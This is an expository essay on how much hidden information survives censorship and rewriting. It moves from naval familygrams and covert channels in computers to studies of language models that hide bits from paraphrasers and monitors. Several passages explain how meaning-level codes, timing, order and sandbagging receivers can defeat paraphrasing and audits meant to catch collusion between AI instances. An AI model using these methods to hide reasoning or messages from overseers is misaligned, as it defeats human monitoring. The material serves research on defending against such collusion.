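The Royal Navy still limits how many words families can send to submarine crews. *Supporting Submarine Families Through Deployment* gives the limit for a Vanguard-class boat, which carries Britain's nuclear missiles, as 120 words a week. The crew cannot reply, because a transmission could reveal where the submarine is. Navy staff handle these "familygrams" much as a censor's office would, although spies among the relatives are not the navy's main worry.

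*Familygrams*, Submarine Family's guide for relatives, describes how the navy checks each message. An officer ashore reads it for codes and bad news, and communications staff type it out in capitals without punctuation. The officer checks the typed version, headquarters checks it again, and the submarine's commanding officer reads it before it reaches the recipient. The navy does not send messages it suspects contain a code.

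Retyping removes anything a sender could hide in handwriting, layout, commas or capital letters, but it leaves every word in its original place. Pryor's prisoner-of-war code, which used three words for each hidden letter, would therefore survive intact and fit 40 letters into 120 words. The two estimates for English put the weekly allowance at about 660 to 1,400 bits, many times the capacity of a field card. The submariner cannot reply, so he cannot ask about a word choice such as "dead" or "deceased". If an officer alters a word and spoils the code, the sender will not find out until the boat comes home.

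A word limit removes honest and hidden information at the same rate. A 300-word letter holds about 1,650 bits at Shannon's one bit per character, and the field card's fourteen phrases hold less than one percent of that. Fussell pointed out that a soldier could not use the card to say "I have lost my left leg". A familygram is long enough for such news, but officers withhold it, usually until the last days of the patrol. In Forces News' *Sub Life*, Able Seaman John Kelly recalls his family telling him that writing to him was "like talking to a wall". Another sailor says some of the younger men come home to find that their girlfriends, after hearing nothing for six months, have left them.

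People who need to say more than a form allows may look for another way to say it. The 1965 manual warned that prolonged, severe restrictions would lead the population to develop clandestine channels outside the censors' control. Every form that reached the office would still meet the 25-word limit, but censors could no longer use that limit to judge how much people were saying to each other.

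## Theory: how much can survive a rewrite

A censor who rewords a text usually leaves some of the sender's choices unchanged. Information theory can measure how much information gets through by treating the censor as noise on a telephone line. The calculation requires only the probability that the censor will turn each wording the sender might choose into each possible result.

### The censor as noise

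Call the text the sender wrote X and the text the receiver gets Y. Before the receiver reads anything, she is uncertain about X. The entropy H(X) measures this uncertainty in bits, and for a letter with forty evenly balanced synonym choices it is 40. After she reads Y, some uncertainty may remain, which is written H(X|Y). The mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

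Mutual information is the number of bits by which the delivered text reduces the receiver's uncertainty about the original. It is 40 bits if the censor changes nothing and zero if he picks every synonym by tossing a coin.

Mutual information also depends on how often the sender uses each wording. Capacity is the highest value she can reach by adjusting those frequencies:

C = max I(X;Y), over all the frequencies with which she might choose X

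A suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any transmission rate below capacity, provided the message is long enough, but no code can do this at rates above capacity.

Even with a much better computer than the censor's, the receiver can't recover information that his rewriting destroyed. Suppose the sender uses a hidden message M to choose a text X, the censor rewrites X as Y, and the receiver makes a guess G from Y alone. Then I(M;G) ≤ I(X;Y), by the data-processing inequality. For example, if the censor delivers "deceased" whether the sender wrote "dead" or "deceased", the receiver gets the same evidence in both cases, and no calculation on it can tell her which word the sender chose.

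This limit still holds if the sender and receiver share a codebook, because they agreed on it before the message existed. It no longer holds if the receiver can also learn about the message by a route other than Y, such as a confirming letter that contains the original word or the timing of the sender's letters.

### Ten percent and forty-nine percent

Suppose each coded word has one synonym, and the censor swaps each word for its synonym with probability p, independently of the others. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel. Its capacity per word is

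C = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the censor swaps 10 percent of the words, h(p) is about 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits per word. Almost half the capacity is lost because the receiver doesn't know which words were swapped.

| Share of words swapped | Bits per word | Bits in a letter with 40 coded words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 40 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 21 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 7.5 |
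| 40% | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 49% | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Above a 50 percent swap rate, the capacity rises again. A censor who swaps every word leaves the full 40 bits, because a receiver who knows this can swap them all back. To close the channel, the censor has to choose each word without regard to what the sender wrote, either at random or by always using the same one.

How much survives also depends on whether the receiver can see where the censor intervened. If he visibly cuts out a tenth of the coded words with a razor blade, 0.9 bits per word survive, compared with 0.53 if he secretly swaps a tenth. A paraphraser with a 49 percent error rate might choose 98 of every 100 words by coin toss and leave the other two unchanged. If the receiver knew which two, she would get 0.02 bits per word, about seventy times the figure in the table.

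Even a the channel with a small capacity can carry a message if the sender repeats it. At a 10 percent error rate, she can send each bit five times and let the receiver take a majority vote, which will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. At 49 percent, sending a single yes or no with 99 percent reliability takes about 13,500 coded words, or about 340 letters. A prisoner allowed one letter a week would need more than six years to send that many, while two AI instances that exchange a thousand messages a day would need about eight hours. The messages could be about anything, since only the choice of synonyms carries the code.

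The formula assumes that the receiver knows which delivered word corresponds to which original one, so it suits a censor who works word by word better than a language model. A paraphraser that merges two sentences or drops a clause can make the receiver lose count, as a single added word would have done with Pryor's groups of three. The sender then has to use some of the capacity to help the receiver keep track of position.

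### What a perfect paraphrase leaves

Even a paraphraser that erased every trace of the original wording would let some information through. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, set out to find the most that could survive. They describe a language model as writing in two steps. It draws a meaning, with probabilities that depend on its prompt, and then draws a wording for that meaning. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and draws a new wording without regard to the old one. The new text therefore depends on the old text only through the meaning, and the data-processing inequality gives

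I(old text; new text) ≤ H(meaning)

The right-hand side is the semantic entropy, the uncertainty in bits about what a text will say, leaving aside how it is worded.

Suppose an AI instance writes a page of advice that makes four points and illustrates each with an example. If it has eight equally useful examples for each point, it can choose among 8⁴, or 4,096, sets of examples, which is 12 bits. The page also has forty places where either of two synonyms would do, which adds 40 bits, so the unaltered page can carry 52. Ideal paraphrasing erases the 40 bits in the synonyms but leaves the 12 in the examples, because rewording an example about a leaking roof doesn't change its subject. Twelve bits are enough to spell only two letters, but they can also select one instruction from a list of 4,096 that both instances know.

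The theorem is a little less general than it looks, because its proof uses the frequencies with which the model normally chooses meanings, while capacity is calculated over any frequencies the sender could choose. Suppose the model normally uses one example half the time and divides the rest evenly among the other seven. The semantic entropy is then 2.4 bits per example, or 9.6 for the page. A sender that uses all eight equally can still pass 12 bits, although an overseer who knows the model's normal frequencies might notice. So the semantic entropy limits a sender that has to keep looking normal, but otherwise the limit depends on how many different meanings are available.

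Motwani and colleagues think no sender could reach the limit on average in practice, partly because language is ambiguous. "She has wings," for example, could describe a bird or be a metaphor, and the receiver may not be able to tell which the sender meant. Practical encoding methods also waste some of the capacity.

With a real paraphraser, the total can exceed the limit because some of the original wording survives. The more general limit is the semantic entropy plus the information the new wording gives about the original wording when the meaning is known. If a paraphraser keeps all the examples but swaps only 10 percent of the synonyms, the limit for the page is 12 bits from the meaning plus 21 from the wording, or 33 bits.

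### Where wording ends

The theorem assumes that a text divides cleanly into meaning and wording, but many texts don't. The four points on the page of advice could appear in 24 different orders, so their order can carry up to 4.6 bits. The paraphraser can remove those bits by sorting the points alphabetically if they are independent, but it has to keep their order if they are steps in a repair. Motwani and colleagues describe a case in which the censor can't tell a necessary order from a signal, because the order in which an AI agent carries out its tasks may depend on outside events that he can't observe.

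In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) tested how well paraphrasing separates the two. They trained language models to summarize loan applications and hide one bit in each summary, indicating whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The model then had to predict the loan decision from the summary. In this artificial dataset, nationality always determined the decision, while predictions based on the finances alone would be right only about 70 percent of the time. The researchers tried six codes, two each in formatting, wording and meaning. With the original summaries, the models predicted every decision correctly.

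A mild paraphraser, told to keep all the details, left much of the wording in place. With a code that used "employment" for English applicants and "job" for Welsh ones, the receiver's accuracy fell only to 84 percent. A more aggressive paraphraser, told to disrupt every possible hidden channel, reduced it to 38 percent. That is worse than chance, but a receiver who is consistently wrong 62 percent of the time can do better than chance by reversing her answers.

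Codes carried by the meaning of the text survived both paraphrasers. In one such code, the summary presented an English applicant's education and occupation as strengths and a Welsh applicant's as weaknesses. Accuracy remained at 100 percent even after the aggressive rewrite.

The aggressive paraphraser also damaged content it was supposed to keep. A model compared samples of the summaries before and after paraphrasing and judged that 16 percent had lost or changed important content, compared with 3 percent for the mild version. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. In another, "full-time" became "permanent", which means something different to a lender. The aggressive paraphraser therefore changed facts that mattered to the decision, while almost all of the code carried by the meaning survived.

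The researchers planted these codes by training on examples, and a loan summary can be slanted in many ways. Codes that a model developed by itself might be messier and easier to disrupt. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail in this way, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

### A censor with a budget

A censor has to keep the open message useful, so he can't remove every hidden bit by delivering a blank page. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding* (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) models this constraint as a game between the sender and the censor. The sender may alter an innocent text, called the host, up to one distortion limit, and the censor may alter the result up to another. A distortion function measures how far each altered text is from the one before it. The receiver decodes what arrives, using a key that the censor doesn't have.

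The hiding capacity is the rate the sender can guarantee against the most damaging attack the censor can afford:

C = max over hiding strategies, min over attacks, of I(U;Y|K) − I(U;S|K)

Here S is the host, K is the key, Y is the delivered text, and U is the coded signal that the sender builds from the host and her message. The first term is what the receiver learns about the signal, and the second subtracts the part that only reflects the host. The sender commits to a strategy before the censor chooses his attack, so the guarantee holds even if he knows her method, as long as he doesn't have the key.

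The earlier *Information theoretic analysis of steganography* (O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger, 1998) showed that the censor's best attack corresponds to the best data compression. A compressor that may lose some quality keeps as little information as it can within the permitted distortion, and the censor wants to do the same. Anderson and Petitcolas's compressor, which keeps one representative of each meaning, is the case where changes of wording count as no distortion and the censor may not change the meaning at all.

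The page with four examples shows what a budget can buy. Suppose the censor may replace one example in four on average, with a random choice from the other seven. Each example then carries

log₂ 8 − h(¼) − ¼ log₂ 7 ≈ 1.5 bits

The page can now carry about 6 bits of hidden information, down from 12. If the rewriter may replace half the examples, it can carry about 2.4 bits. To reduce this to zero, he has to choose all the examples himself, and on average seven in eight will differ from the sender's.

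Even if all eight examples are equally good, replacing them can cause problems in a longer exchange, because the sender may refer back to the leaking roof, which the receiver has never read about. Motwani and colleagues warn that such changes can leave the two sides with different records of the conversation and hurt their work.

The result depends heavily on how the distortion function scores a change. If it counts altered words, forty new synonyms add far more distortion than one wrong figure. If it scores changes of meaning, the synonyms add none and the wrong figure may exceed the limit. For the loan summaries, a useful function would have to treat replacing "annual" with "monthly" as a serious error and replacing "employment" with "job" as a trivial one. The theory assumes this function is given, so somebody has to decide beforehand what honest readers can do without.

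The capacity formula also describes what an ideal code can achieve over long messages. *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* found that many hiding systems of its time operated far below capacity. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) starts from a single transmission and recovers the 2003 formula as the limit for long messages. A short note may therefore carry less hidden information than the formula suggests, or carry it less reliably.

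Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, extended the game to a sender who controls only the meaning, while a fixed random process chooses the wording. This is roughly the position of an AI instance whose output always goes through a paraphraser. They found that the sender's capacity can't exceed that of the classical game, where she hides information in words, unless the rules give her extra tolerance for changes of meaning. Many wordings share one meaning, so she has fewer distinct signals. Their model requires each wording to have exactly one meaning, so it excludes ambiguous sentences such as "she has wings".

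### Measuring what the receiver gains

Capacity gives no indication of what the receiver can do with the bits. Anwar and colleagues propose to measure the benefit directly by comparing two readers of the same text. The Receiver may know the code. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. An auditor gives both of them a task with a known answer and scores them with and without the text. For each reader,

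usable information = best average score with the text − best average score without it

The steganographic gap is the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's. Dividing the gap by the Receiver's usable information gives the share of the text's benefit that the Sentinel can't get.

In one test, researchers trained a model to track a series of coin flips while using "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading its own notes improved the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same notes improved the accuracy of a Sentinel trained without the code words by only about four points, which is 92 percent less.

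The data-processing inequality does not apply to usable information. Decrypting a text adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the text far more useful to a reader who couldn't break the cipher. A rewriter can therefore close the gap either by destroying the code or by translating it into plain English so that the Sentinel can use it too. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to translate the code.

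The measure weights bits by their consequences, which a simple count leaves out. Owen's double line carried one bit, but a reader asked whether he was going to the front would have scored much better with the codebook than without it. A watermark identifying the company that generated a text may carry many bits yet produce no gap if the auditor's task is unrelated to the text's origin.

The measure can also expose a code that no statistical test could find in the text, because it is based on what the readers do. It distinguishes a secret from an open hint as well. In another loan experiment, a model learned to convey the decision through the tone of its summaries, but an untrained Sentinel picked up the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap.

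A gap may, however, reflect a weak or confused Sentinel rather than a secret. In the loan experiment with six codes, one code put the headings in capitals for English applicants and in lower case for Welsh ones, and the gap was 52 points. When the Sentinel restated each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 percent, so about a third of the gap had come from the unfamiliar style. A Receiver that suspects a test could also do badly on purpose, which would shrink the gap and hide a real secret.

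Anwar and colleagues also prove that a gap of zero doesn't rule out a hidden message. Suppose the hidden bit selects one of two rules for the Receiver, either "approve if the ticket number is odd, reject if it is even" or the reverse. If the auditor leaves the ticket number out of the test, the bit is useless and the gap is zero. In real use, the Receiver can see the number, so the bit determines its decision.

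Adding more tests doesn't remove the problem. For any finite list of tasks, the researchers show how to construct a hidden message that produces no gap on those tasks but produces one on a task outside the list. The auditor has to guess what the hidden message is for, and may guess wrong. The auditor doesn't have to guess with the 12-bit limit on the page with four examples, because that limit applies however the receiver uses the page.

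## Engineering practice: normalizing traffic and limiting rates in computer systems

In the early 1970s, when several customers often shared one machine, computer engineers began looking for limits that hold regardless of how the receiver uses a message. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) lists the ways a service program could leak a customer's confidential data to the program's owner, including through the exact amount of the bill. Customers can complain about a program's wrong results, but they usually have no sign that it has leaked their data.

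### File locks and bills

The simplest leak on Lampson's list is a file that the program writes and its owner collects later. Others use parts of the system that people don't usually think of as carrying messages. For example, some operating systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A leaking program with only read permission can open such a file to send a 1, or leave it closed to send a 0. The owner's program then tries to write to the file, and a refusal means 1. With two more files, the programs can signal that a bit is ready and that it has arrived.

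The program can also switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which changes the speed of other programs on the machine. The owner's program only has to measure its own speed to receive the message. This channel is slow and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get a message through unless the effect on speed is exactly zero. A suitable code will also get a message past the censor who swaps 49 percent of the words.

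Complete isolation would stop all these leaks, but a program that may not call any other program can't use the operating system to read a disk. Lampson therefore let a confined program call the operating system, provided that the system's designers had found and blocked every channel through it. He doubted that any rigorous method would find them all, even in a moderately complex system.

The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so that channel must stay open. If the bill can be any amount up to $9,999.99, it has a million possible values and can carry about 20 bits. Rounding it to the nearest hundred dollars reduces this to about 6.7 bits. To reduce it to zero, Lampson proposed that the customer work out the bill from published prices and the service only accept or refuse the job, as with an ordinary purchase order. He called this masking, because the customer decides what enters the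 channel. For a channel such as machine load, the operating system would have to make the program behave as the customer specified, for instance by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson warned that this could take a lot of resources, and that limiting the channel's capacity would take fewer if the customer could accept some leakage.

Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize a reply that Steven Lipner published in 1975. He thought designers could close the file and billing channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing channels based on speed would bring "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Each program would have to run on an artificial clock that depended only on its own activity. Even that might fail, because users could still look at a clock on the wall.

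### One bit per second

The US Department of Defense put numbers on the leakage it would accept in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which set standards for computers that held classified information. The first version appeared in August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. The best-known version dates from December 1985. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three rates.

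| Rate | The guideline's verdict | Bits in a day | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this rate | 8.6 million | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 86,400 | 4.3 minutes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Administrators should be able to audit faster channels | 8,640 | 43 minutes |

The top figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak text as fast as they displayed it. The department tolerated slow channels because many were part of the basic design of shared computers, and slowing them further would also have slowed the machine for legitimate users. Auditing avoided that problem because administrators could let a channel run, log its use and act if they found a serious leak.

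A limit of one bit per second protects long documents much better than short secrets. At five bits per letter, a report of 100,000 words would take about a month to leak. The US government's standard cipher at the time had a 56-bit key, which would leak in less than a minute.

Schroeder de Witt lists three conditions, any one of which would justify treating a slow leak as a limited harm: the sender cannot plan what to leak, the sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small even for that fact. He considers the first a safe assumption for ordinary programs, because they would be as likely to leak a random fragment of the record as a credit score. This seems too generous, since a malicious owner could have written the program to send the credit score. An AI model adds a difficulty because it could pick out a damaging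 fact that nobody had thought of when the system was built.

### Rewriting packet headers

Computers on a network send data in packets. Each packet starts with a header, which contains fields such as addresses, sequence numbers and the number of further relays the packet may pass through. A traffic normalizer is a network device that rewrites these fields before forwarding the packet.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, designed a normalizer to help software that watches a network for attacks. An attacker could confuse this software by sending two versions of the same data. In their example, the packets contain two candidates for each letter of a four-letter word, so the receiving computer might read "root" or "nice" depending on which copies it kept. The normalizer lets only the first copy of each letter through, so both the software and the receiver see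 "noct", which is useless to the attacker.

The researchers went through the headers field by field and found more than 70 such changes. Paxson (2001), in the online version of the same work, lists header padding as a field the normalizer can change without affecting meaning, because receivers ignore it. Other changes can cause problems for some traffic. Raising a low relay count to a high one is harmless to most traffic, but it breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets with deliberately low counts.

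A sender can hide bits in the same fields, and a normalizer that overwrites them removes those bits whether or not it was built for that purpose. *NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen) sorts the fields by how hard they are to clean. A filter can clear an unused field. It can't clear the number from which a connection starts counting its data, because the two computers need it to keep track of that data, but it can replace the number and remember the difference. If the sender starts at 1,000 and the filter changes this to 5,000, the filter adds 4,000 to every later number from that sender. The connection still works, and the change removes whatever the sender encoded by choosing 1,000.

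The hardest fields to normalize are those that also vary in legitimate traffic. A receiving computer reports how much data has arrived and how much more it can take, and a compromised machine can alter either figure slightly to send a bit. A filter can replace the figures with cautiously low ones, but this slows the transfer. Xing and colleagues knew of no effective earlier defence against such channels. Their defence tracks every packet in a connection to work out, as far as possible, what the figures should have been.

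A sender can also test a fixed set of rules. According to *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021), some covert channels adjust automatically to get around a filter. A normalizer can respond by changing its active rules from time to time. *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021) proposes choosing the rules according to the traffic the filter observes rather than a timetable.

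Handley and colleagues conceded that a normalizer can do little if the computers at both ends are compromised. The machines can then exchange encrypted or hidden messages that no header rule will alter. The prisoners in Simmons's story and two cooperating AI instances are in the same position.

### What the user can spare

Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, called the general principle minimal requisite fidelity. This is a degree of accuracy that is good enough for legitimate users but destroys hidden communication, and the filter achieves it by altering everything those users don't need preserved. The team wrote software that hid data in internet traffic and a filter that stopped it, and knew of no earlier published filter that could do this on a live network.

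The principle works better when someone has written down what the user needs. Internet protocols have specifications, so an engineer can look up which values matter. Fisk and colleagues call such traffic a structured carrier. A photograph is an unstructured carrier, because its specification doesn't state how blue the sky has to be. The filter can add noise to a photograph until a viewer would object, but random noise in a packet header could break the connection.

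*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) illustrates this limit with a filter for the output of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Digital pictures store each colour as a number from 0 to 255, and the filter rounds it to one of 64 levels. This changes a colour by at most two units, too little to notice, and destroys anything hidden in the last two binary digits. A sender who knows the rule can use the third digit instead. Removing that digit too would double the largest change to four units, which a viewer might just be able to see.

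The censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" applied minimal requisite fidelity to one word, guessing that the difference wouldn't matter to the family. Applying it fully would mean making every such choice for the sender. But English prose is more like a photograph than a packet header, because no specification defines which choices can be changed without losing something the reader needs. Even the difference between close synonyms may matter to somebody, as it did with "full-time" and "permanent" in the loan summaries.

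Claims became more modest even for structured carriers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) stated on its website that well-known rules gave high assurance that a filter could completely eliminate "any" covert channel in these carriers. Fisk and colleagues later made the same claim only for "certain" channels.

### Timing, length and order

A sender can hide information in the timing of her messages without changing their wording. For example, she can wait one second before a message to send a 0 and two seconds to send a 1. A paraphraser could disrupt this code only by accident, by taking a different amount of time over each message.

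Metere tested several remedies for timing leaks. Rounding the sending times to a coarse grid left about a fifth of the channel open. His filter can also add a random delay to each message, which reduces capacity in proportion to the delay but doesn't close the channel, because the receiver can average out the noise over enough messages. Holding messages and releasing them at a fixed pace reduced the measured leak to zero, because the gaps the receiver sees no longer depend on when the sender finished writing.

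The test used a sender who always had another message waiting. A slower sender could leave some turns empty. With a turn every ten seconds, the pattern of full and empty turns can carry up to one bit in ten seconds, the rate at which the 1985 guideline recommends auditing. Filler messages would hide the empty turns from an onlooker, but a receiver who reads the messages can usually tell which ones are filler. Metere accepts that a sender can always pass one bit by writing or not writing, as Owen could with his field cards. Longer intervals only slow this down, so one turn an hour still allows at most 24 bits a day.

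Honest users have to wait as well. With a turn every ten seconds, a single message waits five seconds on average, and a batch of 60 takes ten minutes. An exchange of 100 messages, each written in response to the last, would take more than eight minutes longer. On a busy network the delays matter much more. Xing and colleagues explain that delaying packets reduces a connection's throughput. They add that engineers can't easily limit the delays to connections with covert channels, because ordinary congestion also produces odd gaps. NetWarden therefore tries to make up for the delays, for example by making the network look faster to the sender so that it sends faster. In its designers' own tests, the net effect on performance was small.

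A sender can also encode information in a message's length. If a message can have any length from 1 to 4,096 characters, its length can carry 12 bits. Padding messages with filler so that only four sizes remain reduces this to 2 bits, and padding them all to a single size reduces it to none. But if every message is padded to 4,096 characters, a 200-character note takes up about twenty times the space it needs. Padding also has the same weakness as filler messages: it hides the length from somebody watching the line, but a receiver can ignore the filler and count the rest. To hide the length from the receiver too, the censor has to fix the length of the text itself.

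Order is usually the easiest of the three to deal with. Programs often exchange records whose named fields can appear in any order without affecting the meaning. Ten fields can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so the choice of order can carry about 21.8 bits of hidden information. Sorting the fields alphabetically removes all of it in a fraction of a second. The same method works for a batch of pictures, which Metere's filter sorts by a digital fingerprint of their contents. But the pages of a slide deck have to stay in order, so the filter doesn't sort pictures that an approved program has digitally signed. The operator then has to trust that program not to hide information in the order.

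Metere tested the text and timing parts of his filter against programs written to hide messages. By default, the filter changed only things that no reader would miss, such as invisible characters and field order. It flagged codes in synonyms, spacing and punctuation every time but let them through intact. With every option switched on, it closed all the tested channels, including the synonym channel, where it replaced the words in each group of synonyms with one standard word. Metere, who works for the software company Enclawed, wrote both the attacks and the defence, and ran only 20 trials of each attack. An outside attacker might use synonyms missing from the filter's list.

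The filter also revives the idea of a permitted rate. It keeps an allowance of hidden bits for each destination, which grows over time. The filter deducts the number of bits a message might hide, and it delays or cancels suspicious messages once the allowance runs out. For example, a block of 100 seemingly random characters might hide 600 bits, which is ten minutes' allowance at one bit per second. The filter can limit only what it recognizes as possible hidden data.

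### Nine bits and a comment field

AI instances can report to each other on forms as restrictive as the printed field postcard. Suppose one AI instance checks another's computer code and may report only a verdict with 4 allowed values, a type of fault with 8 and a part of the program with 16. The number of possible reports is 4 × 8 × 16 = 512, so a report can carry at most

log₂ 4 + log₂ 8 + log₂ 16 = 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 bits

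As with the wartime forms, this total includes the honest content.

The limit holds only if the software strictly enforces the format. If the sender can put the three fields in any order, there are 3,072 possible reports, or 11.6 bits. If it can leave fields blank, there are 765, or 9.6 bits. A program can prevent both by reading the three values, rejecting any not on the list and writing a new record itself. The operator also has to limit how often the instances report. One report every ten seconds carries 0.9 bits per second, just under the acceptable rate in the 1985 guideline, while one report a second carries 9 bits per second.

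Suppose a developer adds a comment field of up to 200 characters, perhaps because the eight fault types don't cover everything. If the field accepts any of the 95 printable keyboard characters, it can carry about 1,300 bits, nearly 150 times as much as the other three fields together. Even if a censor passes only ordinary English, 200 characters carry about 200 bits by Shannon's estimate. Without a length limit, the field's capacity is unlimited. A field for a file name, a reference number or an exact price can have much the same effect, as Lampson's bill did.

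Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, compared fixed formats with other defences, using small open models of seven and eight billion parameters. A decoder tried to recover a hidden value from the agents' messages. With unaltered messages, it was right 31.5 percentage points more often than always guessing the most likely value would have been. Paraphrasing reduced this advantage only to 24.1 points. A fixed format reduced it to zero, and the agents completed 83 percent of tasks exactly as required, compared with 60 percent after paraphrasing. The tasks presumably suited a fixed format, and a better decoder might have found something in the fixed-format messages that this one missed.

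The result of zero did not hold for every kind of work. In Tailor's wider tests, the decoder gained about 2 points when the agents summarized texts but about 35 when they planned or negotiated. Planning often has several equally good answers. If the rules allow a choice among M of them, the choice can carry log₂ M bits even when every field is valid. For example, if the checking instance finds faults in two parts of the program but can report only one at a time, it can send a hidden bit by choosing which to report first.

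Tailor's remedy is to choose between equally good answers with a public random number that the sender can't influence. The software has to identify which answers are equally good and check that the sender followed the number. In the strictest version, the sender supplies a cryptographic proof with each message, which typically takes 27.5 seconds a turn, or about 46 minutes for an exchange of 100 messages. If the sender proves only about one message in six, the others take less than a millisecond each.

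## Experiments: hidden bits that survive a language-model paraphraser

In Tailor's 2026 tests, paraphrasing removed less than a quarter of the decoder's advantage. Paraphrasing appeared much more effective in Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 experiments, where at most about 3 hidden bits survived per kilobyte of paraphrased text. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different codes, texts and ways of scoring the receiver. The meaning of the 2023 figure also depends on how the researchers arrived at it.

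### A model that hides its working

Roger and Greenblatt published the work in 2023, when both were at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They were mainly concerned about a model that hides messages for itself. Language models solve many problems better if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, which a person or a program can read to check what the model is doing. But a model could hide an intermediate result in its wording and use it a few sentences later, so the visible text would not show all of its reasoning. A model that can do this could also hide messages for other instances.

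The researchers first showed that hidden reasoning can help a model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions from invented users whose views the model could work out only in steps. For example, a user might give his year of birth and say he liked the president elected when he was a certain age. The researchers trained some copies of the model to reply immediately with the opinion the user would share, and others to first hide the result of the calculation in harmless-looking text.

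The copies that replied immediately matched the user's opinion 54 percent of the time, and those with hidden working matched it 80 percent. The 80 percent is an average over six training runs, and in two of them the model never learned to use the code accurately. Copies that wrote the same harmless text at random did no better than those that replied immediately, so the improvement came from the hidden result, not the extra words.

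The model learned this only because the researchers taught it. Roger and Greenblatt cite a finding by Lanham and colleagues, also from 2023, that rewording a model's reasoning on mathematical and logical problems made little difference to its answers. Models of that time were therefore probably not hiding anything in the wording. But other software had already learned to hide information without being told to. In 2017, Chu and colleagues found that CycleGAN, a program that converts pictures from one type to another and back, was hiding information in the converted picture that helped it reconstruct the original.

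The researchers had no natural code to test, so they built six. The senders and receivers were computer programs that could call a language model as often as they needed. The researchers reasoned that if paraphrasing defeated the best codes people could build this way, it would also defeat any worse code that a model developed, but this argument fails if a model can develop a better one.

### Encode, paraphrase, decode, score

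In each trial, the sender received a question and a random string of bits, and had to answer the question while hiding the string in the answer. A paraphraser rewrote the answer, and the receiver tried to recover the string from the question and the rewritten answer. Finally, another language model judged the quality of both the original and the rewritten answer.

The last step constrained both the sender and the paraphraser. Training rewards good answers, so it would tend to eliminate a sender whose code made its answers worse. If the paraphraser removed the code by ruining the answer, the low score would show it.

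The researchers took questions from two public collections. They used 256 instructions from AlpacaEval, a varied set with many open-ended requests, and 254 multiple-choice mathematical problems from AQUA-RAT. On the mathematical problems they scored only the explanation and ignored whether the final choice was correct, because any paraphraser can copy an answer letter (A to E). An answer's score was the share of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred it to a reference answer from another model.

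They expected the mathematical explanations to be easier to paraphrase, because a rewriter can keep most of their value by extracting a few key steps. An open-ended request leaves the sender many more choices.

In most of the experiments, GPT-4 was also the sender and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was the paraphraser, to imitate a trusted model that can't read the code. Some codes required access to the sender's word probabilities, so for these the researchers used Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, as the sender. In those tests the paraphraser was probably more capable than the sender, so they don't imitate a weak censor facing a strong sender well.

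The researchers gave the paraphraser one of two sets of instructions. In plain paraphrasing, it saw only the answer and had to change the format and phrasing while keeping all the information. In context-aware paraphrasing, which combines rewording with redaction, it also saw the question and had to keep only the information relevant to answering it. If the sender added an aside about the weather to an answer about exercise, the plain paraphraser would have to reword the aside, whereas the context-aware one could leave it out.

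A context-aware paraphraser might ignore the original and answer the question itself, which would remove the code but also discard the stronger model's work. The researchers checked for this on the mathematical problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases of GPT-4's explanations scored better than explanations it wrote itself, even those it wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint.

The sender had to commit to its method first. The researchers expected that in real use, a company would finish training the sender and then train a paraphraser to work against it. They therefore left out codes that exploited weaknesses in this particular paraphraser, which training could presumably remove. But they didn't train a paraphraser themselves, so they assumed this benefit of training without testing it.

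### From recovered strings to bits

The researchers counted how often the receiver recovered the whole string correctly. They assumed that the other strings arrived completely scrambled, with every wrong string equally likely. If the string has n bits and a share f of the strings arrive intact, the capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The two terms after n are the uncertainty that remains about the decoded string for somebody who knows which string the sender hid. Suppose the string has 4 bits and arrives intact half the time. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible wrong strings, so

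C = 4 − 0.5 × log₂ 2 − 0.5 × log₂ 30 ≈ 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits

Half the strings arrive intact, but the receiver gains only about a quarter of the information because she doesn't know which ones are intact. If she did, she would gain 2 bits per string. If only one string in sixteen arrives intact, the same rate she would get by guessing, the formula gives zero.

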